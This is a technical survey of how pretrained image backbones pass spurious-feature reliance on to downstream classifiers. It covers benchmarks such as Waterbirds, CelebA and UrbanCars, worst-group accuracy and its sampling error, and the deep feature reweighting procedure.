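# Comparing pretrained backbones by the spurious reliance that downstream models inherit

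## Background: pretrained backbones, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A pretrained backbone is a neural network that has already learned, usually from a very large collection of images, to turn an input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Engineers seldom train an image classifier from scratch. Instead, they build one for their own task, called the downstream task, on a published backbone, often with only a few thousand labelled images. The classifier inherits regularities that the backbone learned in pretraining. Some of these involve spurious features, cues that correlate with a class in the training data but do not define it, such as the water behind a duck. The duck itself is the core feature. Two classifiers for the same task can rely on the water to different degrees if they are built on different backbones.

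Backbones differ in what they learned from. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict labels that people have assigned, usually those of ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone. For instance, the network may learn to give two altered copies of one photograph similar feature vectors, which is roughly how SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the DINO family work. Image-text pretraining, used by CLIP and SigLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption are close to each other in a shared space. These models need far more data than ImageNet-1k contains. The original CLIP models used 400 million image-text pairs, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers training sets of up to 12.8 billion.

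There are three common ways to turn a backbone into a classifier. Zero-shot classification involves no downstream training. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model assigns each image to the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. This requires a backbone with a matching text encoder. A linear probe keeps the backbone frozen and trains a linear classifier on its feature vectors. Fine-tuning also updates the backbone's weights by continuing to train it on the downstream images.

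### Waterbirds

Most of the literature on spurious features in images uses the Waterbirds dataset, which is the running example here. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which come with pixel-level outlines of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds (gulls, pelicans, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes and others) form the class "waterbird", and every other species is a "landbird". The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

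In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. A group is all the images that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, which here is the background, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of each group, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same training counts, which sum to 4,795. The accuracies in the last column below are invented for a worked example.

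| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | 466 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 133 | 69% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 | 96% |

Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets show half of the birds in each class on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues could choose this split because they generated the images themselves. They chose it because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few test images to measure accuracy reliably.

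### Worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is meant to expose classifiers that rely on the background, but average accuracy hides this reliance. A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water would be right on 4,555 of 4,795 images (95%) in data with the training proportions, but wrong on every waterbird on land.

The standard remedy is to report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups, $D_g$ for the test images in group $g$, and $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to image $x$ with true class $y$. Then

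$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The background-only classifier has a WGA of zero. Some papers report the complement: Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use worst-group error, which is one minus WGA.

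With the invented accuracies in the table, the average weighted by training counts is

$$\frac{3498 \times 99 + 184 \times 80 + 56 \times 69 + 1057 \times 96}{4795} \approx 97.3\%$$

while WGA is 69%, the figure for waterbirds on land. If the classifier got every one of those birds wrong, the weighted average would fall by less than a point, to 96.5%.

Papers differ in how they compute average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training proportions, as in the calculation above, so that the average describes data like the training data. Others report plain accuracy on the balanced test set, as does *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which also points out the difference. With the validation counts as weights, the invented classifier's average is 88.0%, which differs by more than nine points from its average under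 the training proportions. WGA is the same under both conventions, which is one reason to compare backbones on it.

The real results are similar to those in the invented example. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimizes average loss and does nothing to counter spurious features. The model reached a weighted average accuracy of 97.3% and a WGA of 60.0%, although it classified every training image correctly in all four groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can fit the training set by using the background for the majority and memorizing the few exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, and that this takes less memorization than relying on a harder core feature throughout.

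A low WGA does not prove that a model relies on the background. A backbone that represents birds poorly could yield accuracies near 70% in all four groups, and its WGA would match that of the worked example. The accuracy gap between groups of the same class distinguishes the two cases. In the worked example, accuracy is 96% for waterbirds on water and 69% for waterbirds on land, which suggests reliance on the background, since the kind of bird is the same.

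### Inherited and newly learned reliance

A linear probe on a pretrained backbone may score badly on waterbirds on land for two reasons. The backbone's features may already favour the background, because pretraining made water and forest easier to read off the feature vector than birds. Or the probe may have learned from the downstream data, where 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, that water predicts waterbirds. Only the first kind of reliance is inherited, since the second is newly learned and would arise to some extent on any backbone in which the background is detectable.

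Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, isolated inherited spurious reliance by testing cues that were absent from the downstream data. ImageNet models associate a round yellow shape with the tennis ball class and a chain-like pattern with the chain-link fence class. CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, has neither class. Salman and colleagues overlaid the shape and the pattern on CIFAR-10 test images. The overlays changed the predictions of classifiers that started from an ImageNet backbone, whether the backbone was frozen or fully fine-tuned, but not those of classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

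A simple linear model accounts for this. Let a pretrained classifier have weights $w$, and adapt it by gradient descent on downstream examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Each example contributes the gradient

$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = (\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

which is a multiple of $x_i$, $\sigma$ being the logistic function. Training can therefore move $w$ only in directions that the downstream examples span. If a cue lies in a direction that none of them contains, its weight stays exactly where pretraining left it.

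When the downstream data do contain the cue, how much of the inherited reliance survives depends on which layers are trained. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to ImageNet dog pictures before pretraining, then added the same square at random to downstream images of all classes, so that it no longer predicted the class. Some sensitivity to the square remained with a frozen backbone, but full fine-tuning removed it. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned all layers in every experiment and are accordingly more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify gender and three others to detect hats, bangs or chubbiness, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 images for 11 other facial attributes. The gender-trained backbone produced no more gender bias (a difference in false positive rates between women and men) than the others for seven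 attributes, and more for the remaining four. That difference faded with more fine-tuning data, after about 512 images for earrings but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

The results of these two papers are fairly compatible, although the papers are sometimes contrasted. Inherited reliance persists when the downstream images never show the cue or when the backbone stays frozen. Full fine-tuning can overwrite it if enough images contradict the cue. Waterbirds falls between these cases because the background doesn't match the bird in only 240 of its nearly 4,800 training images.

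The cleanest evidence for newly learned spurious reliance comes from keeping the features fixed and changing the correlation in the training data. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, trained linear probes on a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% for probes trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set and 82.9% for probes trained on a similar number of images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. Because the backbone was identical, the downstream correlation accounts for most or all of the difference of about 23 points. The remaining shortfall from 100% is harder to attribute. Some of it may be inherited from the backbone, but waterbirds are still the rarer class in the balanced data, and some birds are hard to classify.

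Darbinyan and colleagues also found that a linear layer could predict both the bird class and the background well from the frozen features. A model therefore relies on the background only if the backbone encodes it and the classifier on top gives it weight. Izmailov and colleagues similarly attribute worst-group performance to how well the backbone represents the core features and how much weight the last layer gives them.

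The two sources interact, however, so they are hard to separate in practice. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They generated images of a circle and a square, made each shape's colour a partial predictor of the class, and varied the shapes' sizes. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds fill much of a photograph, so they are probably highly available to begin with. In a downstream task, the data determine the background's predictivity, while the backbone strongly affects its availability. Lovering and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for language models. As summarized in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning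 of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that a feature's extractability after pretraining, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts its influence on the model's decisions.

Pretraining can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on pictures of dogs and cats with a shortcut cue came to depend on the cue. When the same network started from ImageNet weights and was trained on the same pictures, it depended more on the animals. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the core feature was already easy to extract. A backbone's good score may therefore reflect pretraining on the downstream classes as much as any general tendency to ignore backgrounds.

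Most benchmark scores don't isolate the reliance a model inherits from its backbone, because the WGA of a fine-tuned model also depends on the correlation in the downstream data and the details of training. Training details alone can outweigh a difference between backbones. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with a much stronger weight penalty, still using ERM, its WGA fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, it was 6.7%. Zero-shot scores come closest to measuring inherited reliance alone, because they don't depend on a correlation in downstream training data. Sarridis and colleagues note that zero-shot use also leaves no later stage at which to correct this reliance.

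The same difficulty arises with larger systems built around a vision backbone. *SpurLens* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compared their accuracy on images with and without strong spurious cues. The gap was about as large as in the complete model, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder. But the classifiers were trained on labelled images, so this gap too reflects both the encoder and the data used to train the classifiers.

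### The two questions

Someone choosing a backbone first wants to know which property best predicts WGA: pretraining data, pretraining objective, architecture or size. Published backbones tend to differ in several of these at once, so only a matched comparison, in which the models differ in a single design choice, can separate their effects.

The other question is whether the backbone matters more than the mitigation method. A mitigation method is any step during or after downstream training that is meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Two will come up often. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on data in which every group is equally frequent. A method's effect can also depend on the backbone. The method in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) raised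 worst-case accuracy on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious cues, by 45 points on CLIP and by 3 on DINOv3.

For years, few researchers studied the backbone itself. Izmailov and colleagues observed in 2022 that almost all papers with results on Waterbirds used the same one, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. This was a sensible way to compare mitigation methods, since every method started from the same features, but it could not show how the backbone affected the results. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds with a range of architectures and pretraining strategies, and Sarridis and colleagues have since tested 194 image-text models zero-shot on other benchmarks. Papers on new methods have been slower to change. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a pretrained ResNet-50 for its image datasets, citing earlier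 practice, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still reports its Waterbirds results on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

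## Choosing a benchmark

Researchers who compare backbones for spurious reliance mostly test them on Waterbirds, CelebA or UrbanCars. These datasets do not measure the same thing, so the choice of benchmark can change which backbone looks best. When Sarridis and colleagues tested their 194 image-text models zero-shot, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had UrbanCars WGAs of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

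### CelebA hair colour

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from any other colour, and the spurious feature is gender, because women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set. Izmailov and colleagues count 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is usually the accuracy on blond men, who are less than 1% of the data.

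The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds, since nearly half of non-blond people are men. By the same counts, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so a classifier that detected only gender would do best by never predicting "blond". Gender still matters because it changes how much evidence of blond hair a classifier needs. Low accuracy on blond men can reflect reliance on gender, the rarity of the blond class (15% of the images), or both. As in Waterbirds, comparing groups within the same class, here blond women and blond men, helps to separate the two.

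CelebA's main advantage is that its photographs are real and unedited. Hair colour is also not an ImageNet class, so a backbone is less likely to score well just because it learned the classes in pretraining. But no simple edit changes only the gender in a photograph, so CelebA only allows comparisons between different people. It also doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds or nearby objects. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels, assigned by an outside annotator, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

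### UrbanCars

UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), has two spurious features: the background and an added object. Each image shows a car cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a scene from Places, with a smaller object beside it. The classes are urban cars (sedans, coupes, hatchbacks) and country cars (SUVs, pickups, vans). Urban scenes include alleys and gas stations, and country scenes show forest, field or desert roads. Urban objects include fireplugs and traffic lights, and country objects are cows, horses or sheep. Two classes, two kinds of background and two kinds of object give eight groups.

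UrbanCars has 4,000 training images of each class, so it avoids the class imbalance that complicates Waterbirds and CelebA. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each match the class with probability 0.95, independently of each other. Both match the class in about 90% of the images, and both conflict with it in only 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000.

Classifiers do very badly when the background and a co-occurring object both conflict with the class. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained with ERM reached 98.5% accuracy on data like the training set. Its accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the class, 10.1 points lower when only the co-occurring object did, and 61.4 points lower when both did. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. So a backbone could look fairly robust on a benchmark with one cue and still fail when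 two cues point to the same wrong class.

UrbanCars also allows a more direct test of spurious reliance than WGA. Its images consist of layers, so an experimenter can replace the background without changing the car or the object. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background changed 22.9% of the ResNet-50's predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%. The car is identical in both versions, so difficulty in telling cars apart cannot by itself explain a changed prediction.

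The obvious drawback is that images with pasted cars are not natural photographs. Results also vary between papers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports a 15.3-point drop for a conflicting background under ERM, nearly twice the figure above. Training settings probably account for some of this difference. The dataset's creators also don't hold the rights to the backgrounds, so they distribute code instead of finished images, and laboratories may be working with slightly different copies.

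Some zero-shot errors on UrbanCars may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from the spurious features. A prompt containing "urban" or "country" would name the background as well as the class, so Sarridis and colleagues prompted with car types instead, using compact, sports and sedan for urban cars and truck, jeep and pickup for country cars. But the country class also contains many minivans and cargo vans, which none of these prompts describes.

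### Overlap between Waterbirds and pretraining data

A backbone can do well on Waterbirds because it learned to recognize the birds during pretraining. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to fit a last layer on the frozen features of ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k. WGA was 94.0%, compared with 94.3% when they had also trained the backbone on Waterbirds. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially for backbones with large-scale pretraining.

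Whether the overlap is a flaw depends on the purpose of the comparison. A backbone that already separates gulls from warblers is useful for building a bird classifier, but its benchmark score is poor evidence for someone building a classifier of machine parts.

The overlap is harder to check for image-text models, because their captions come from the web and have no fixed list of classes, and the training images of some models are not public. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that CLIP's training data contain existing robustness benchmarks. UrbanCars could have the same problem, because its cars and backgrounds come from older public datasets.

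One way to reduce overlap is to use images unlike anything in ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues included satellite photographs (WILDS-FMOW) and chest X-rays (CXR-14) for this reason, but neither is a clean test of spurious reliance. The groups in the satellite data are world regions, and the aim is to do well in all of them, which doesn't require a model to ignore the region. In the X-ray data, the spurious feature is a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition the model has to detect, a collapsed lung. Izmailov and colleagues knew of no images of healthy patients with a drain, so they couldn't use the data to test whether a model would wrongly diagnose such patients with a collapsed lung.

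### Testing whether a benchmark is valid

Bell and colleagues proposed three tests for benchmarks of spurious reliance and applied them to results for 22 mitigation methods. First, training with empirical risk minimization (ERM) should produce unequal accuracy across groups, since otherwise there is nothing to mitigate. Second, mitigation methods should differ in worst-group accuracy (WGA). Third, a benchmark's results should agree most with those of benchmarks where the spurious feature causes similar difficulty.

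To measure that difficulty, they trained the same network twice. One model, $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$, was free to use the spurious feature. The other, $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$, weighted each example inversely to the size of its group, which penalizes reliance on the feature. Their statistic is the log ratio of the likelihoods that the two models give to the correct labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

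$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious feature is a large part of what makes the task hard. For the third test, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks and measured how fast agreement fell as the difference in $K$ grew. The last column below gives this rate, and the two columns before it give standard deviations in percentage points.

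| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread of WGA across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

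ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying backgrounds, fails all three tests. The text task MultiNLI and the image task Animals vs. Plants fail the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its spurious feature is the continent where the photograph was taken, which a model can hardly detect, so a sound test should reject this benchmark. Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests.

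The ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark. In published results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. Worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods. The best method on Waterbirds also differs between sets of results, since LISA comes first in Bell and colleagues' own table.

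They recommend computing $K$ for one's own data and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as both of the averaging rules they tried. On MetaShift, however, it picked a method with a WGA of 72.3%, while averaging over valid benchmarks would have picked one with 80.0%.

These results only partly carry over to backbones. Bell and colleagues ranked methods on a fixed network, a ResNet-50 for images, and $K$ depends on the network. A benchmark that passes with a ResNet-50 might fail the first test with a stronger backbone, if that backbone has nearly equal accuracy in all groups. The line between passing and failing is also not sharp. The spread across methods is 2.96 points for Animals vs. Plants, which passes the second test, and 2.16 for ImageNetBG, which doesn't. Still, anyone comparing backbones can run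 the first two tests on their own results, with backbones in place of methods.

### The dispute over CounterAnimal

Waterbirds and UrbanCars use composite images. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from photographs on the nature-observation site iNaturalist to test CLIP models on natural backgrounds. It covers 45 animal classes, with 7,174 photographs on an "easy" background and 5,926 on a "hard" one. For example, a CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

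Wang and colleagues found that every CLIP model in their main comparison was at least 9 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy on the easy photographs lost less. The team concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features and that CLIP's training objective offers no additional protection. This contradicted earlier results on variants of ImageNet, where CLIP models had looked more robust.

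Wang and colleagues chose their photographs in a way that weakens the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models. They selected the data with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. They kept classes where its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, then labeled the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy easy and hard. This guaranteed a large gap for that model, and related models probably share some of its weaknesses. The selecting model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points from easy to hard backgrounds, against 23.5 for the same architecture trained on OpenAI's data. ImageNet models had no part in the selection, and they had also trained on labels for exactly these classes. The comparison with them is therefore uneven, even though Wang and colleagues intended the dataset to target CLIP and left the selecting architecture and its training data out of their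 analysis of scale.

A second objection is that the gap may not come from backgrounds at all. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) analysed the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. They grouped the patches of each image into clusters, blocked the model's attention to one cluster at a time, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mostly outside the animal.

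The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the gap. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of errors overall. Agarwal and colleagues point out that pose, viewpoint and scale also differ between the easy and hard photographs, since a flamingo against the sky is likely to be flying.

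*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by classifying the animals with their backgrounds masked out. For some CLIP models the gap stayed about the same, at around 10 points for one and 6 for another, so background alone cannot explain it.

The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds, though. A model can rely mostly on the animal and still use the grass to choose between two similar species, and their procedure would count the resulting error as a confusion between similar animals. Their own benchmark, COVAR, also shows a large effect. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings. The same CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of this loss may come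 from flaws in the generated images. COVAR then varies scale, viewpoint, rotation and other factors separately, for 396,000 images in all. They used it to compare 18 CLIP variants.

CounterAnimal is a reasonable check on whether a CLIP model recognizes animals in unusual settings. However, its accuracy gap between common and unusual backgrounds does not measure background reliance, and the benchmark is a poor basis for ranking CLIP against ImageNet backbones.

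### More classes and slower cues

Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars all have two classes, so random guessing gets 50% accuracy in every group. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced two datasets with four classes each, SpuCoAnimals with 8 groups and SpuCoSun with 16. SpuCoAnimals has as many groups as UrbanCars, so comparing the two gives some indication of what the extra classes change. Joshi and colleagues found that methods that raised worst-group accuracy on the four-class data tended to lose more average accuracy.

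SpuCoSun also varies how quickly a network learns the spurious feature. One version has a fairly uniform cue that is learned early in training, and the other has a more varied cue that takes longer to learn. Under ERM, WGA was 21.9% with the fast cue and 29.3% with the slow one, while average accuracy was about 96% with both. Some mitigation methods first guess which training images belong to the rare groups, and Joshi and colleagues report that these methods struggle with the slow cue. The gap between average accuracy and WGA was larger with the slow cue for two of the three such methods, but smaller for the third, EIIL.

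Comparing backbones on the two versions could show whether pretraining that protects against an easy cue also protects against a harder one. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared methods. They did find that poor training settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, so comparing backbones on these datasets requires tuning each one carefully.

### Sampling error in worst-group accuracy

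WGA depends on the images in a single group, which is often small. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. The test set appears to have 180, because the four CelebA scores that Bell and colleagues report (87.78%, 87.41%, 87.22% and 85.37%) are all multiples of 1/540 after rounding, as averages over three runs on 180 images would be.

The groups in UrbanCars are smaller still. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports a test set of 500 images, a number that doesn't divide evenly into eight groups. If it means 500 per class, each group has 125 images, and one image changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The three UrbanCars scores at the start of this section, 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%, are all multiples of 0.8, which is consistent with this reading.

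If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85% accuracy on 180 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 180}$, or about 2.7 points. The table gives it in points for other cases, including the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, which many researchers use to choose training settings.

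| Smallest group | Images | At 70% accuracy | At 85% accuracy | At 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars test | 125 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Waterbirds validation | 133 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| CelebA test | 180 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The difference between two backbones' scores is noisier than either score. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference at 85% on CelebA is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.7$, or about 3.8 points, so the gap would have to exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Many published gaps are smaller. In Bell and colleagues' results, DFR leads group DRO on CelebA by 87.78% to 87.22%, a difference of one image. The best CelebA WGA among the backbones that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned with ERM was 51%, for a ResNet-101, and the models with the highest average accuracy had WGAs between 40% and 50%. At that level, a gap would have to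 be about 10 points to be significant.

Testing both backbones on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 180 images, only backbone A is right on 13 and only backbone B is right on 7. A leads by 6 images, or 3.3 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{13+7}/180$, or 2.5 points. The lead is still unconvincing, but this test is more sensitive than one that treats the errors as independent. It requires the predictions for each image, which a table of WGAs doesn't provide.

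Retraining with new random seeds does not remove the sampling error, because every run uses the same test images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, the ERM model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 20.0%, with a spread of 1.3 points over three seeds. The sampling error from having only 125 images in the worst group could be as high as 3.6 points.

WGA also has a downward bias. Write $\hat{p}_g$ for the measured accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for the true accuracy. Then

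$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{p}_g\right] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{p}_g\right] = \min_g p_g$$

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is biased downward because the minimum tends to pick out a group whose test images happened to be hard. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 85% in all eight UrbanCars groups. With 125 test images per group, its expected WGA is about 80.5%. If two groups are tied at 85% and the other six are much easier, the expected WGA is about 83.2%. If one group is far worse than the rest, there is almost no bias. The bias is therefore larger for a backbone with even accuracy across groups than for one with a single bad group, so WGA understates the advantage of the more robust backbone.

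Picking the highest score among many backbones biases that score upward. If 20 backbones all had a true worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 85% on CelebA and independent errors, the best measured score would be about 90% on average. The effect is smaller in practice because the backbones share test images, but the top-scoring backbone will usually do somewhat worse on new data.

Reporting each group's accuracy and size lets readers judge both problems. Researchers can also avoid the downward bias by choosing a group in advance, such as blond men, or by finding the worst group on one half of the test images and measuring its accuracy on the other half. They can also generate more test images for UrbanCars and Waterbirds, though placing the same few hundred cars or birds on new backgrounds adds less information than using new cars or birds.

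## Choosing how the backbone is used in the test

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k can have a WGA from 60% to 93% on Waterbirds, depending on how the experimenter turns it into a classifier. The table below shows four ways to do this. Darbinyan and colleagues measured the linear probe, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured the other three in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, which introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR).

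| Use of the ResNet-50 | Backbone | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Frozen | Skewed training set | 60.2% | not tested |
| DFR | Frozen | Group-balanced validation images | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ERM | Fine-tuned | Skewed training set | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DFR | Fine-tuned | Group-balanced validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

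The ranking of backbones can also change. In tests by Izmailov and colleagues, a ResNet-101 had the best CelebA WGA under ERM but not after DFR. A ConvNeXt Large then led with 92.2%, and the models with the highest average accuracy scored best. They conclude that some models do well under ERM because their last layer weights the features better, even though the features are no better.

A zero-shot score comes closest to measuring inherited reliance, but this ResNet-50 can't produce one because it has no text encoder. When the groups are unlabelled, a linear probe on the skewed training set shows what to expect from a frozen backbone, and fine-tuning with ERM shows what to expect from updating all the weights.

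A classifier trained with DFR gains little from using the background, so the DFR score mostly reflects how well the features separate the classes. A backbone can have a high DFR score and still produce a classifier that relies heavily on backgrounds after ordinary training. For example, the features of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 in the table gave a Waterbirds WGA of 74.9% with the original last layer and 92.9% with a new one.

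### Deep feature reweighting

DFR works because a classifier that relies on the background has often learned the core feature too. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, and its WGA was 73.8%. When they placed the same test birds on a plain grey background, its WGA rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained and tested on grey backgrounds. The model could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

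The procedure for replacing that layer is as follows:

1. Run held-out images through the backbone and save the feature vector that enters the last layer. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the held-out images are the validation set.
2. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
3. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
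4. Fit a logistic regression to the rescaled features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Draw new random subsets until there are ten fitted models, then average their weights.

Write $B_k$ for the $k$-th balanced subset, $z(x)$ for the rescaled features of image $x$, and $y = \pm 1$ for its class. Each fit solves

$$(w_k, b_k) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_k} \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w^\top z(x) + b)}\right) + \frac{1}{C}\lVert w \rVert_1$$

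and the final classifier uses the averages $\bar{w} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_k w_k$ and $\bar{b} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_k b_k$. The only setting to tune is $C$. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation set with each of seven values, picked the value with the best WGA on the other half, and refitted on the whole set.

The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features and only 532 images are available for fitting. Without it, WGA fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helps most on CelebA, where a single fit reached about 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%. Two labs that both report "DFR" could therefore get results several points apart for reasons unrelated to the backbone.

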